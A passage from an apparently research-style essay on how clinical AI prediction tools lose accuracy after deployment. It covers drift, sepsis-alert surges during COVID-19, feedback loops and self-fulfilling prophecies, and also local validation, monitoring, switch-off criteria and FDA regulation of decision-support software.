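Most of this evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, of the University of California San Francisco, objects that doing better on tasks such as diagnosis doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. He points to the Kenyan trial, where AI improved the notes without a significant effect on treatment failure. His objection is a good reason to demand trials that measure patient outcomes, but it applies equally to claims that a physician makes AI safer. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. Patients' preferences matter, but they don't show which arrangement is more accurate.

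The case for using AI without a physician is strongest when the AI is clearly more accurate, has all the information a physician would use, and gets quick feedback on its decisions. Adjusting insulin doses nearly meets these conditions, because blood sugar readings soon reveal a poor dose. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

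Physicians add more when they have information the AI lacks, such as the clinical history in Agarwal's experiment or the findings of a physical examination. They also add more where nobody has checked the AI's accuracy on local patients. In the first example, a physician working alone was more accurate than the AI alone or the two together once distribution shift had cut the AI's accuracy to 70%.

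A hospital can also divide cases between the AI and its radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy in their experiment would send most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its prediction. That policy uses the AI's probabilities to decide who reads each case, so it could fail if a shift in the data made the AI confidently wrong. No radiologist would see the cases assigned to the AI alone.

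## Change after deployment and feedback from the tool itself

A tool that is accurate when a hospital introduces it may not stay accurate, even if nobody alters the software. This can happen because of drift, which is distribution shift that develops after a site starts using a tool. Much of it comes from unrelated changes at the hospital. But the tool can also cause drift, because doctors who act on its predictions change the outcomes it was built to predict.

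### Why an unchanged model gets worse

A model's formula stays fixed, but the meaning of the numbers it receives can change. Suppose a laboratory adopts a new test for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and the new test reads 10% higher than the old one. The model would overstate patients' risk of kidney failure. A new record template can cause similar errors if nurses stop filling in a field that the model uses, or if the template enters "normal" by default.

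New treatments and new kinds of patients change the risk the model is predicting. If a new drug halves deaths from a disease, a model fitted to earlier patients will predict about twice as many deaths as occur. A change in coding rules affects only the recorded diagnoses used to judge the model. If coders start using a broader definition of sepsis, the model will seem to miss more cases, even though its advice is as good as before.

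Fernández-Narro and colleagues found an abrupt change of this kind in 2.6 million emergency calls from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained models to judge from dispatchers' notes whether a caller's life was in danger. At the end of 2014, the service changed its protocols and the system that stored its information, and models trained only on the earliest calls did worst on later ones. Drift can also make a task easier. Every model did unusually well on calls from 2020, which the team attributes to lockdown, when there were fewer injuries and routine emergencies.

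Slower changes can also make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, including 11 with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its results on the earlier patients.

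### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *The clinician and dataset shift in artificial intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes the episode and argues that dataset shift is the norm in medicine.

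In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, counting at most one per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

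The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals cancelled operations, which left fewer healthy patients in hospital. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that the model had become worse at finding sepsis. Many of the alerts may have identified people in danger, since more than a quarter of hospital patients with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat a virus. Even an accurate alert could therefore have prompted the wrong response when nurses had little time to spare.

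### Four unchanged systems at one organisation

Gradual drift is harder to notice than a surge in alerts. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds. System A predicted whether a ward patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours, and system B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and system D used CT and MRI scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days.

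Each cell below gives the result at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
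| D, imaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

All four systems got worse. In systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the AUROC had fallen by only 0.01. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed little change. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails first. System D fits this less well, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and the change in its calibration slope over the same period could have been due to chance.

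A slope of 0.71 means the model's estimates are too extreme. If the slope is the only error, about 83% of patients given a 90% risk have the outcome, as do about 17% of those given a 10% risk. Among patients given a 2% risk, about 6% have the outcome, three times the estimate. A doctor who took one of system A's estimates at face value would therefore be too alarmed if it was high and too reassured if it was low.

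The intercept of −0.36 complicates this, because on its own it means that about 41% of patients given a 50% risk have the outcome. Both errors overstate the risk for high-risk patients, but they have opposite effects for low-risk patients. Kopanitsa does not say whether the intercept was estimated with the slope held at 1, so it is unclear which error was larger.

Kopanitsa then compared the monthly calibration slope with other changes at the organisation. A more negative number in this table means a stronger link with worsening calibration.

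| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Later data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing and late inputs tracked the decline much more closely than demographics did, and chance could explain all four demographic figures. In systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. It is plausible that these gaps contributed to the decline, because a model that receives yesterday's blood pressure instead of today's has less information about the patient's current condition. The hospital could also see these problems immediately, whereas the outcomes needed to check calibration took one to three days for system A and up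 to eight weeks for system C.

However, these are only associations. Missing data and miscalibration grew over the same months, and something else, such as a busier hospital, could have caused both. The study covers one organisation, which may have had an unusually disruptive two years. Because Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, nobody can check whether the same products declined elsewhere. The results are good evidence that validated tools can decline this much without any change to the software, but they don't show how common such declines are.

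### Models that kept their accuracy

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the Epic model silently at nine hospitals, checked its performance every week from March to August 2024, and found no drift. The model had been trained on patients from early 2023. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but the weekly checks covered ranking and precision, not calibration. The same checks might also have missed the early decline in Kopanitsa's systems A and B, where the AUROC barely moved in the first six months.

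Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) did examine calibration in a longer study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They built models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, trained them on patients up to 2017 or 2018, and tested them on patients from later years, up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury.

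The labels may be part of the reason. The sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, and the researchers had already found that mislabelling distorted the number of cases in some years. The kidney injury labels came from standard clinical criteria, which don't depend on coders. Kidney injury was also about ten times as common as the other two conditions, so its calibration was easier to measure precisely.

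The shifts in calibration did not significantly change the models' net benefit at the thresholds the team considered relevant. Unlike at the US hospitals, alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Most of these results, like the earlier ones for kidney-injury models in US veterans' hospitals, agree with Kopanitsa's finding that a model's ranking of patients tends to outlast its calibration. But the German results also show that a measurable shift in calibration doesn't always affect decisions.

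### When a tool prevents what it predicts

A tool that works can also appear to overstate risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never falls, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

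Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of test results that leads to septic shock in 40% of them under ordinary care. A new tool gives each of them a 40% risk and raises an alert, because its threshold is 20%. Doctors treat 90 of the 100 early, and early treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases that would otherwise occur. The number who go into shock is

90 × 40% × 25% + 10 × 40% = 9 + 4 = 13

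The tool has prevented 27 cases of shock, but its positive predictive value in this group has fallen from 40% to 13%. An analyst who saw only the predictions and outcomes would conclude that the tool overstates risk threefold.

If the hospital then retrains the tool on these records, the tool will learn that the pattern carries a 13% risk. That is below the threshold, so the alerts will stop. If doctors then go back to their earlier habits, the cases will return.

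| | Before the tool | Original tool | Retrained tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the tool gives these patients | none given | 40% | 13% |
| Alert | no | yes | no |
| Patients who go into shock | 40 | 13 | 40 |

A second retraining would raise the estimate to 40% again, and the cycle could repeat. The retrained tool makes the same kind of mistake as the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, but here an earlier version of the tool prompted the treatment that lowered the risk. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates based on such records may remove useful signals from a model.

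Feedback can also make a tool look better than it is, for example when an alert prompts staff to place the orders that count towards the Sepsis-3 label. The same may have happened with Kopanitsa's system A if its warnings led staff to move patients to intensive care.

Kopanitsa did not model feedback, so feedback could have contributed to the results. The two systems that lost the most calibration, A and B, were also the two that prompted staff to act quickly. But large-scale prevention is unlikely to explain system A's decline, because the share of patients who went to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%.

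### Simulations of retraining

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated how much damage this feedback could do. Using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, they simulated doctors acting on models' predictions of death and acute kidney injury. They varied how often the doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. For the first two scenarios below, they measured specificity at the threshold that kept sensitivity at 90%.

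| Simulated scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model of death once, after using it | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Building a model of death after using a model of kidney injury | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Using both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

In the first scenario, the retrained model would identify the same share of patients who die but raise more false alarms. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical* (2023), models trained on the altered records performed worse than the original in every scenario. These results suggest that retraining, a common response to drift, can make a successful tool worse.

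The second scenario shows that one tool can spoil the data for another. Kidney injury raises the risk of death, so doctors who use a tool to predict and prevent it also prevent some deaths. The records then contain many patients who had early signs of kidney trouble and survived. A new model trained on those records to predict death will rate the signs as less dangerous than they would be without the first tool. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that in the third scenario, acting on one model's prediction makes the other's out of date. The second model would need fresh data to correct its prediction.

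The ranges are wide because they depend on the researchers' assumptions about doctors and treatments, and hospitals rarely know in advance which assumptions hold. If clinicians ignored most alerts, there would be little feedback. The simulations also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data, not images or text. Evidence from real hospitals is scarce, though Kopanitsa cites a 2026 report by Day and colleagues on an algorithm that had become harder to retrain because it worked well in clinical use.

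### Predictions that make themselves come true

Feedback can also hide harm. If doctors withhold treatment because a tool predicts a bad outcome, the patient may do badly for lack of treatment, and the prediction will look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital treats only the patients who a model predicts will live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients radiotherapy would help most.

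The following figures are invented. There are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The model ranks patients better because the hospital has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would consider it a success despite the additional deaths.

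A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survived. But if the hospital then recalibrated the model, the model would predict 30% survival for these patients, which would be accurate for as long as the hospital kept withholding treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar spiral with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their example, a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies. After the hospital retrains the model on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would have no data from these patients to show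 it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a deliberately simple case with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before doctors had the tool, they treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat one group and not the other, based only on whether the prediction is above a threshold. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

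Suppose that, under these conditions, the hospital treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. If the treatment helps both groups, or helps one and has no effect on the other, the AUROC cannot fall. The policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefited. This is true however accurate the model was initially, so a good result in external validation does not rule out harm.

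Because only one group's treatment changes, the direction of the change in AUROC shows whether patients gained or lost.

| What changes when the hospital adopts the tool | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor predicted outcome lose a treatment everyone had | harm | benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome gain a treatment no one had | benefit | harm |
| High-risk patients gain a treatment no one had | harm | benefit |
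| Low-risk patients lose a treatment everyone had | benefit | harm |

The third row resembles a sepsis alert that prompts early treatment. In that case, a falling AUROC would be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this might change how we interpret the Epic model's weak results in Michigan, but they offer no evidence that its alerts were preventing sepsis there.

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not affected outcomes in either group. Either doctors treated patients as before, or their changes to treatment made no difference. A tool that improves treatment should therefore lose some calibration, so stable calibration is not always a sign of success. The result doesn't apply to a model used only to tell a family what to expect, since such a model isn't meant to change treatment.

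Real hospitals rarely meet all these conditions. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a tool arrives, and they don't all follow its threshold afterwards. Most models also use many features, and drift from other causes can change the AUROC at the same time. The table is therefore an unreliable test of a particular tool. But the mechanism doesn't need extreme assumptions. In the team's numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even with treatments that helped on average. No one has yet shown how often this happens to real patients.

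The risk is probably greatest in decisions to stop life support, because a patient who dies after treatment stops cannot show that the prediction was wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that nothing can be learned even when the patient would have died anyway, since the record looks the same in both cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced. It also suggests separately analyzing patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis, because their outcomes can show whether the prediction was too pessimistic.

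## Local validation, monitoring and regulation

A tool can lose accuracy when it moves to a new hospital or when a hospital changes, so a developer's results don't show how accurate it will be for a given hospital's patients next year. A hospital can protect itself by running the tool without showing clinicians its output, choosing its own threshold, recalibrating or retraining the model, introducing it in stages, monitoring it, and deciding in advance when to switch it off, since each step catches failures that the others miss.

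### Silent evaluation

A silent run comes first because wrong predictions can't affect anyone's care. It tests the hospital's scanners, file formats and data feeds as well as the model. A silent run in Toronto showed researchers that a change of file format had made their kidney model useless. One in London showed that a mammography system would have recalled more than twice as many women as the first human readers did.

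A silent run also records what happens to patients before the tool influences their treatment. These results are hard to get once doctors see the tool's warnings, because doctors who act on a correct warning may prevent the outcome it predicted. The hospital should keep these results as a baseline for later checks.

Hospitals can also use silent running to compare two versions of a tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe four US health systems that kept version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model running silently on the same patients when they switched to version 2. Such a comparison may favour the visible version, because clinicians see only its alerts, which can prompt the tests and treatment that make an alert count as correct.

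A silent run misses anything that depends on how staff respond.

### How many patients a local test needs

A test of sensitivity uses only patients who have the condition. If the true sensitivity is *p* and the hospital wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d*, the number of these patients it needs is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 138 patients who have the condition (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). If 3% of patients have it, the hospital has to run the tool on about 4,600 patients to include that many.

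| True sensitivity | Margin, percentage points | Patients with the condition | Encounters at 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 35 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 5 | 138 | 4,600 |
| 90% | 3 | 384 | 12,800 |
| 60% | 5 | 369 | 12,300 |

Emory's six hospitals recorded 1,880 encounters with sepsis in two months, so a hospital group of that size would see 138 in less than a week. A small hospital with 1,000 encounters a year would see about 30 sepsis cases in that time and need more than four and a half years to reach 138. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. If the small hospital stopped after one year and the tool had caught 27 of 30 cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 74% to 97%.

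Large hospitals have the same problem with subgroups. Suppose 10% of patients belong to a particular ethnic group and have the condition as often as everyone else. A test with 138 cases would include about 14 from this group. If the tool detected 10 of those 14, its sensitivity in the group could plausibly be between 45% and 88%. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% in this group to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would need 46,000 encounters.

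Someone also has to decide which patients had the condition, including among those the tool did not flag. A hospital can save time by taking 138 confirmed cases from old records, but those cases exclude patients whose illness no clinician recognised, for whom the tool might be most useful. Small hospitals could pool their data instead, though a pooled result can hide poor performance at one hospital.

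### Local thresholds, recalibration and retraining

The same score can mean different things at different hospitals, as it did for Epic's version 2. A hospital can use its silent run to find a threshold that catches enough cases without raising more alerts than its staff can handle.

Choosing a local threshold corrects for a general rise or fall in scores. It can't fix poor ranking of patients, and a single threshold may still detect far more cases in some groups than in others. A threshold based on 30 cases is also imprecise, for the same reason that the small hospital's estimate of sensitivity is imprecise.

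If staff see the predicted risk itself, the hospital also needs to check calibration. Suppose a tool predicts 60 cases among 1,000 patients but only 30 occur. Re-estimating the intercept would roughly halve every patient's odds, so a risk of 50% would fall to 33% and a risk of 10% to about 5%. This changes only one number, so it needs far less local data than retraining, which may change thousands.

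*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested local retraining on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community. The model used laboratory results, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both community and academic hospitals. Starting with community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but the 0.01 difference is too small to show that either approach was better. Further training on hospitals of the same type helped at six of the seven. More data did not always help. At the seventh hospital, the best model came from leaving one particular hospital out of the training data, and adding more community patients steadily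 worsened results at the academic hospitals.

Recalibration and retraining both depend on correct local labels. If the labels record the cost of care, or outcomes that the tool has already changed, a hospital will fit the model more closely to the wrong target.

### Staged rollout

The next step is to show the output to a few wards or clinics before the rest. This can reveal problems that a silent run can't, such as alerts that go to a nurse who is off duty or recommendations that staff misunderstand. If the hospital randomly chooses the order in which wards start, the wards still waiting are a fair comparison group. The Saudi trial of sepsis screening used this design in 45 wards.

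A small first stage of a rollout will usually miss rare harms. If 300 patients pass through it without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%. Managers may also start with their most enthusiastic ward, whose staff will probably check the tool's advice more carefully than staff elsewhere. A rollout of a few months is unlikely to reveal a slow loss of skill among clinicians.

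### Monitoring by comparing inputs

The most direct way to monitor a tool is to keep checking its predictions against outcomes. This catches any loss of accuracy large enough to measure, but it can be slow. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that it is also difficult, because people have to keep labelling new cases.

Hospitals can get earlier warnings by monitoring the input data. The simplest checks count missing and late data, and these counts tracked the decline of the four systems Kopanitsa followed. More general detectors test for any difference between new and old patients' data.

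One kind of detector is a model trained to tell old images from new ones. If it does this better than chance on images it has not seen, the new images differ from the old ones. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch and colleagues tested this method on simulated changes in a collection of 130,486 retinal photographs. They trained the detector on 1,000 images from before each change and 1,000 from after it. The table gives the share of runs in which it detected the change.

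| What changed | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of other illnesses | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients' ethnicity | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Image quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Patients' sex | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detector could identify a change in the proportions of male and female patients only after training on 30,000 images, and even then it did so only 79% of the time. Missing this change would have done little harm, because the model that graded eye disease had a sensitivity of 66% for both men and women. However, the model's sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, and the detector was fairly good at detecting a change in patients' ethnic mix.

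False alarms stayed close to the rate the researchers had chosen, but they add up if a hospital tests often. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce two or three a year. Some other alarms will detect real but harmless changes, like the one a detector would have raised at the hospital where the pathology model became slightly more accurate.

Subasri and colleagues used a different detector, which compares the mortality model's predictions for old and new patients. It flagged changes in how often one hospital ordered blood tests for heart failure (BNP) and blood clots (D-dimer). The model performed worse for some patients after these changes. After the change in BNP testing, for example, its AUROC fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system. The detector found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage.

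It also found no overall shift between the pandemic and earlier years, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave, when the team looked at the data 14 days at a time. A hospital that pools months of data could therefore miss a brief but serious change.

All these detectors can catch a harmful change only if it alters the inputs or the predictions. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives an example of a change they could miss. A COVID-19 mortality model trained before vaccines were available would greatly overstate the risk of death for vaccinated patients. If the model doesn't receive vaccination status, the patients' data might look much the same as before, and the problem would show up only in their outcomes.

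Subasri and colleagues also used their detector to decide when to update the model. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. Training on recent data worked best, because longer periods made the model forget earlier patterns or fit noise.

They report that during the pandemic, these updates raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. This figure is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the groups of diagnoses the paper describes. Updating plausibly helped, but probably by much less. The test was also a simulation on past records, so it couldn't show what happens when the model's predictions influence the data used to update it.

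### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A hospital would rather know how accurate a tool is than whether its data have changed. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a method that estimates accuracy from the tool's confidence scores. It is designed mainly for acquisition shift, a change in how data are collected, such as a new scanner.

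Suppose a skin-lesion model is 90% confident on average when it diagnoses melanoma, but only 70% of those diagnoses are right at the original hospital. At a new hospital, its average confidence in melanoma diagnoses is 80%. A simple version of the method would subtract the same 20-point gap and estimate that 60% are right. MOVAL makes a separate correction for each diagnosis, because models tend to be overconfident about common conditions and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages several such estimates.

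The researchers compared the estimates with the true results on three classification tasks. One used skin lesions from several institutions and the other two used everyday photographs.

| Measure | Average error of the best existing method, percentage points | Average error of MOVAL, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| PPV | 27.3 | 24.1 |

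MOVAL estimates overall accuracy well, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects a rare disease. Its estimates of sensitivity were off by about 16 points on average. For a model with a true sensitivity of 90%, a local test on 138 patients would be off by about two points. MOVAL did better on models that outline organs or lesions on MRI scans, where its average error in the overlap score was 3.4 points for two-dimensional images and 7.7 for three-dimensional ones.

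The method assumes that the link between confidence and correctness is the same at the new site. The pathology model is consistent with this, since its confidence fell at the one hospital where its accuracy fell. But Li and colleagues warn that the link may not hold if the kind of patients changes, experts label cases differently, or anything else severely alters the model's behaviour. They recommend checking a small sample of labelled cases in those situations, and when the hospital cares most about PPV and the condition is rare, as in most screening programmes.

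Ulichney and Coston's method of reweighting recorded errors also rests on assumptions that a hospital can't check from the data the method uses.

### Tools that abstain

A tool can also decline to answer when its confidence is low or the case looks unfamiliar, and pass the patient to a clinician. If the tool that misclassified 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones abstained on every hard case and no easy ones, its error rate on the rest would be 2% wherever it was used. But clinicians would have to handle 50 of every 1,000 cases at the clinic with few hard cases, and 400 of every 1,000 at the other.

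When a model abstains on cases it might get wrong, it leaves them for a person to handle, which is safer only if someone is free to do so. Google's retinal system abstained in Thailand when it rejected poor photographs, so some patients had to travel to a specialist. A fair test also has to count abstentions, such as the first-hour sepsis cases left out of the test of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model.

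Abstention works only if a tool can identify the cases it will get wrong. Checks for unfamiliar cases flag images unlike anything in the original data, so they should catch a blurred photograph or a scan of the wrong organ. Koch and colleagues point out that these checks are unsuitable for detecting a change in the mix of patients, because each new image still resembles some of the old ones. They would also give a tool no reason to abstain on a patient from a group that was in the original data but for which it had always performed badly. Low confidence is also an unreliable warning when a model relies on a shortcut. The pathology classifier that labelled malignant tissue normal because of the hospital it came from did so with high confidence.

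### When to switch a tool off

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. A hospital can act sooner if it has decided in advance what to measure, what result will trigger a pause, who can order the pause, and what staff will do without the tool.

Suppose hospitals paused sepsis alerts when the share of patients with an alert reached twice its usual level. Michigan and three other health systems, taken together, would have reached that limit early in the pandemic, but pausing the alerts might have hidden warnings about patients who were in danger. It may be better to review the alerts urgently when they increase, and to shut them off immediately when a data feed breaks.

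A hospital needs a lower limit on the number of alerts as well as an upper one. Staff notice when a tool sends too many alerts, but they are unlikely to complain if it stops flagging ill patients. Neither limit will catch a gradual decline in which false alarms replace true ones and the total stays the same.

### External validation or recurring local validation

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into testing a tool elsewhere before hospitals adopt it and how much into testing it again at each hospital. Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that recurring local validation should replace external validation. Each hospital would test a tool on its own patients before using it and keep retesting it while it was in use.

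Much of the evidence on distribution shift supports local validation, because a tool that performs well in one place may not perform well in the next. External results also go out of date. They may also not apply from one hospital to another if each retrains the tool on its own records, as users of Epic's version 2 did.

The usual view is that a tool should pass external validation before it is used. Baydili and colleagues call for independent external and prospective validation, and for surveillance once the tool is in use. An external test can keep hundreds of hospitals from spending money on a poor tool. It can also expose a shortcut, such as recognising the hospital, that would improve the tool's results in a test on the developer's patients.

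The strongest argument against relying only on local tests is that they can be too small to detect a drop in sensitivity. Suppose a hospital tests its tool on 138 patients with the condition every year. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 78%, the hospital would have about a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant drop. If it fell to 85%, the chance would be about one in four. A hospital with 30 cases a year would be much less likely to detect either drop.

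Replacing external validation entirely with local testing would leave small hospitals with very little evidence. They need external results from hospitals like theirs, and can use a short local test to find large failures such as a broken data feed. Large hospital groups have the resources to repeat full local tests, and if they publish the results, other hospitals can use them as external evidence.

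### How much testing takes place

Most authorised tools have no published evidence of their effect on patients' health. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only three FDA-authorised devices with a registered study designed mainly to measure this. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the number of authorised devices has since passed 1,600.

Many hospitals don't test predictive models on their own data. In a 2023 survey, 65% of US hospitals reported using such models (Nong et al., *Health Affairs*, 2025). Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a "test" could be anything from a full silent trial to a quick look at a few cases. Practice may also have improved since 2023.

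### Which tools the FDA regulates

US law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the law. To fall outside the definition, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
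3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA had published a more restrictive version in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions the law did not require. The main change in the revised guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still does not think such software meets the third criterion, but it will not enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

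| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Rules not enforced |
| Estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulated |
| Gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Detects or highlights an abnormality on a scan | Regulated |
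| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Regulated |
| Advises patients directly | A device, though the FDA does not enforce its rules for some low-risk products |

A language model that suggests diagnoses to doctors could therefore reach US hospitals without FDA review. Its maker would have to explain in plain language what data the tool relies on and how well it performed in validation, and the tool should flag missing or unexpected inputs. This information would help a hospital plan its own tests, which might be the only independent check on the tool.

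The FDA regulates urgent alerts partly because of automation bias, since a clinician in a hurry has little time to question a recommendation. This is sensible, but the dermatology experiment with citations showed that automation bias can persist even when there is time to check.

### Model updates and monitoring after authorisation

A manufacturer that changes a regulated model may need new authorisation. For expected updates, the FDA accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new scanner, and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking new authorisation each time. This suits planned retraining better than continual updating, where nobody knows in advance what the next version will be like.

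The FDA has also suggested that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring a device's performance once it is in use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* says the plan would include ways to detect changes in performance, look for causes such as data drift, and issue corrections promptly. An authorised change plan could speed up those corrections.

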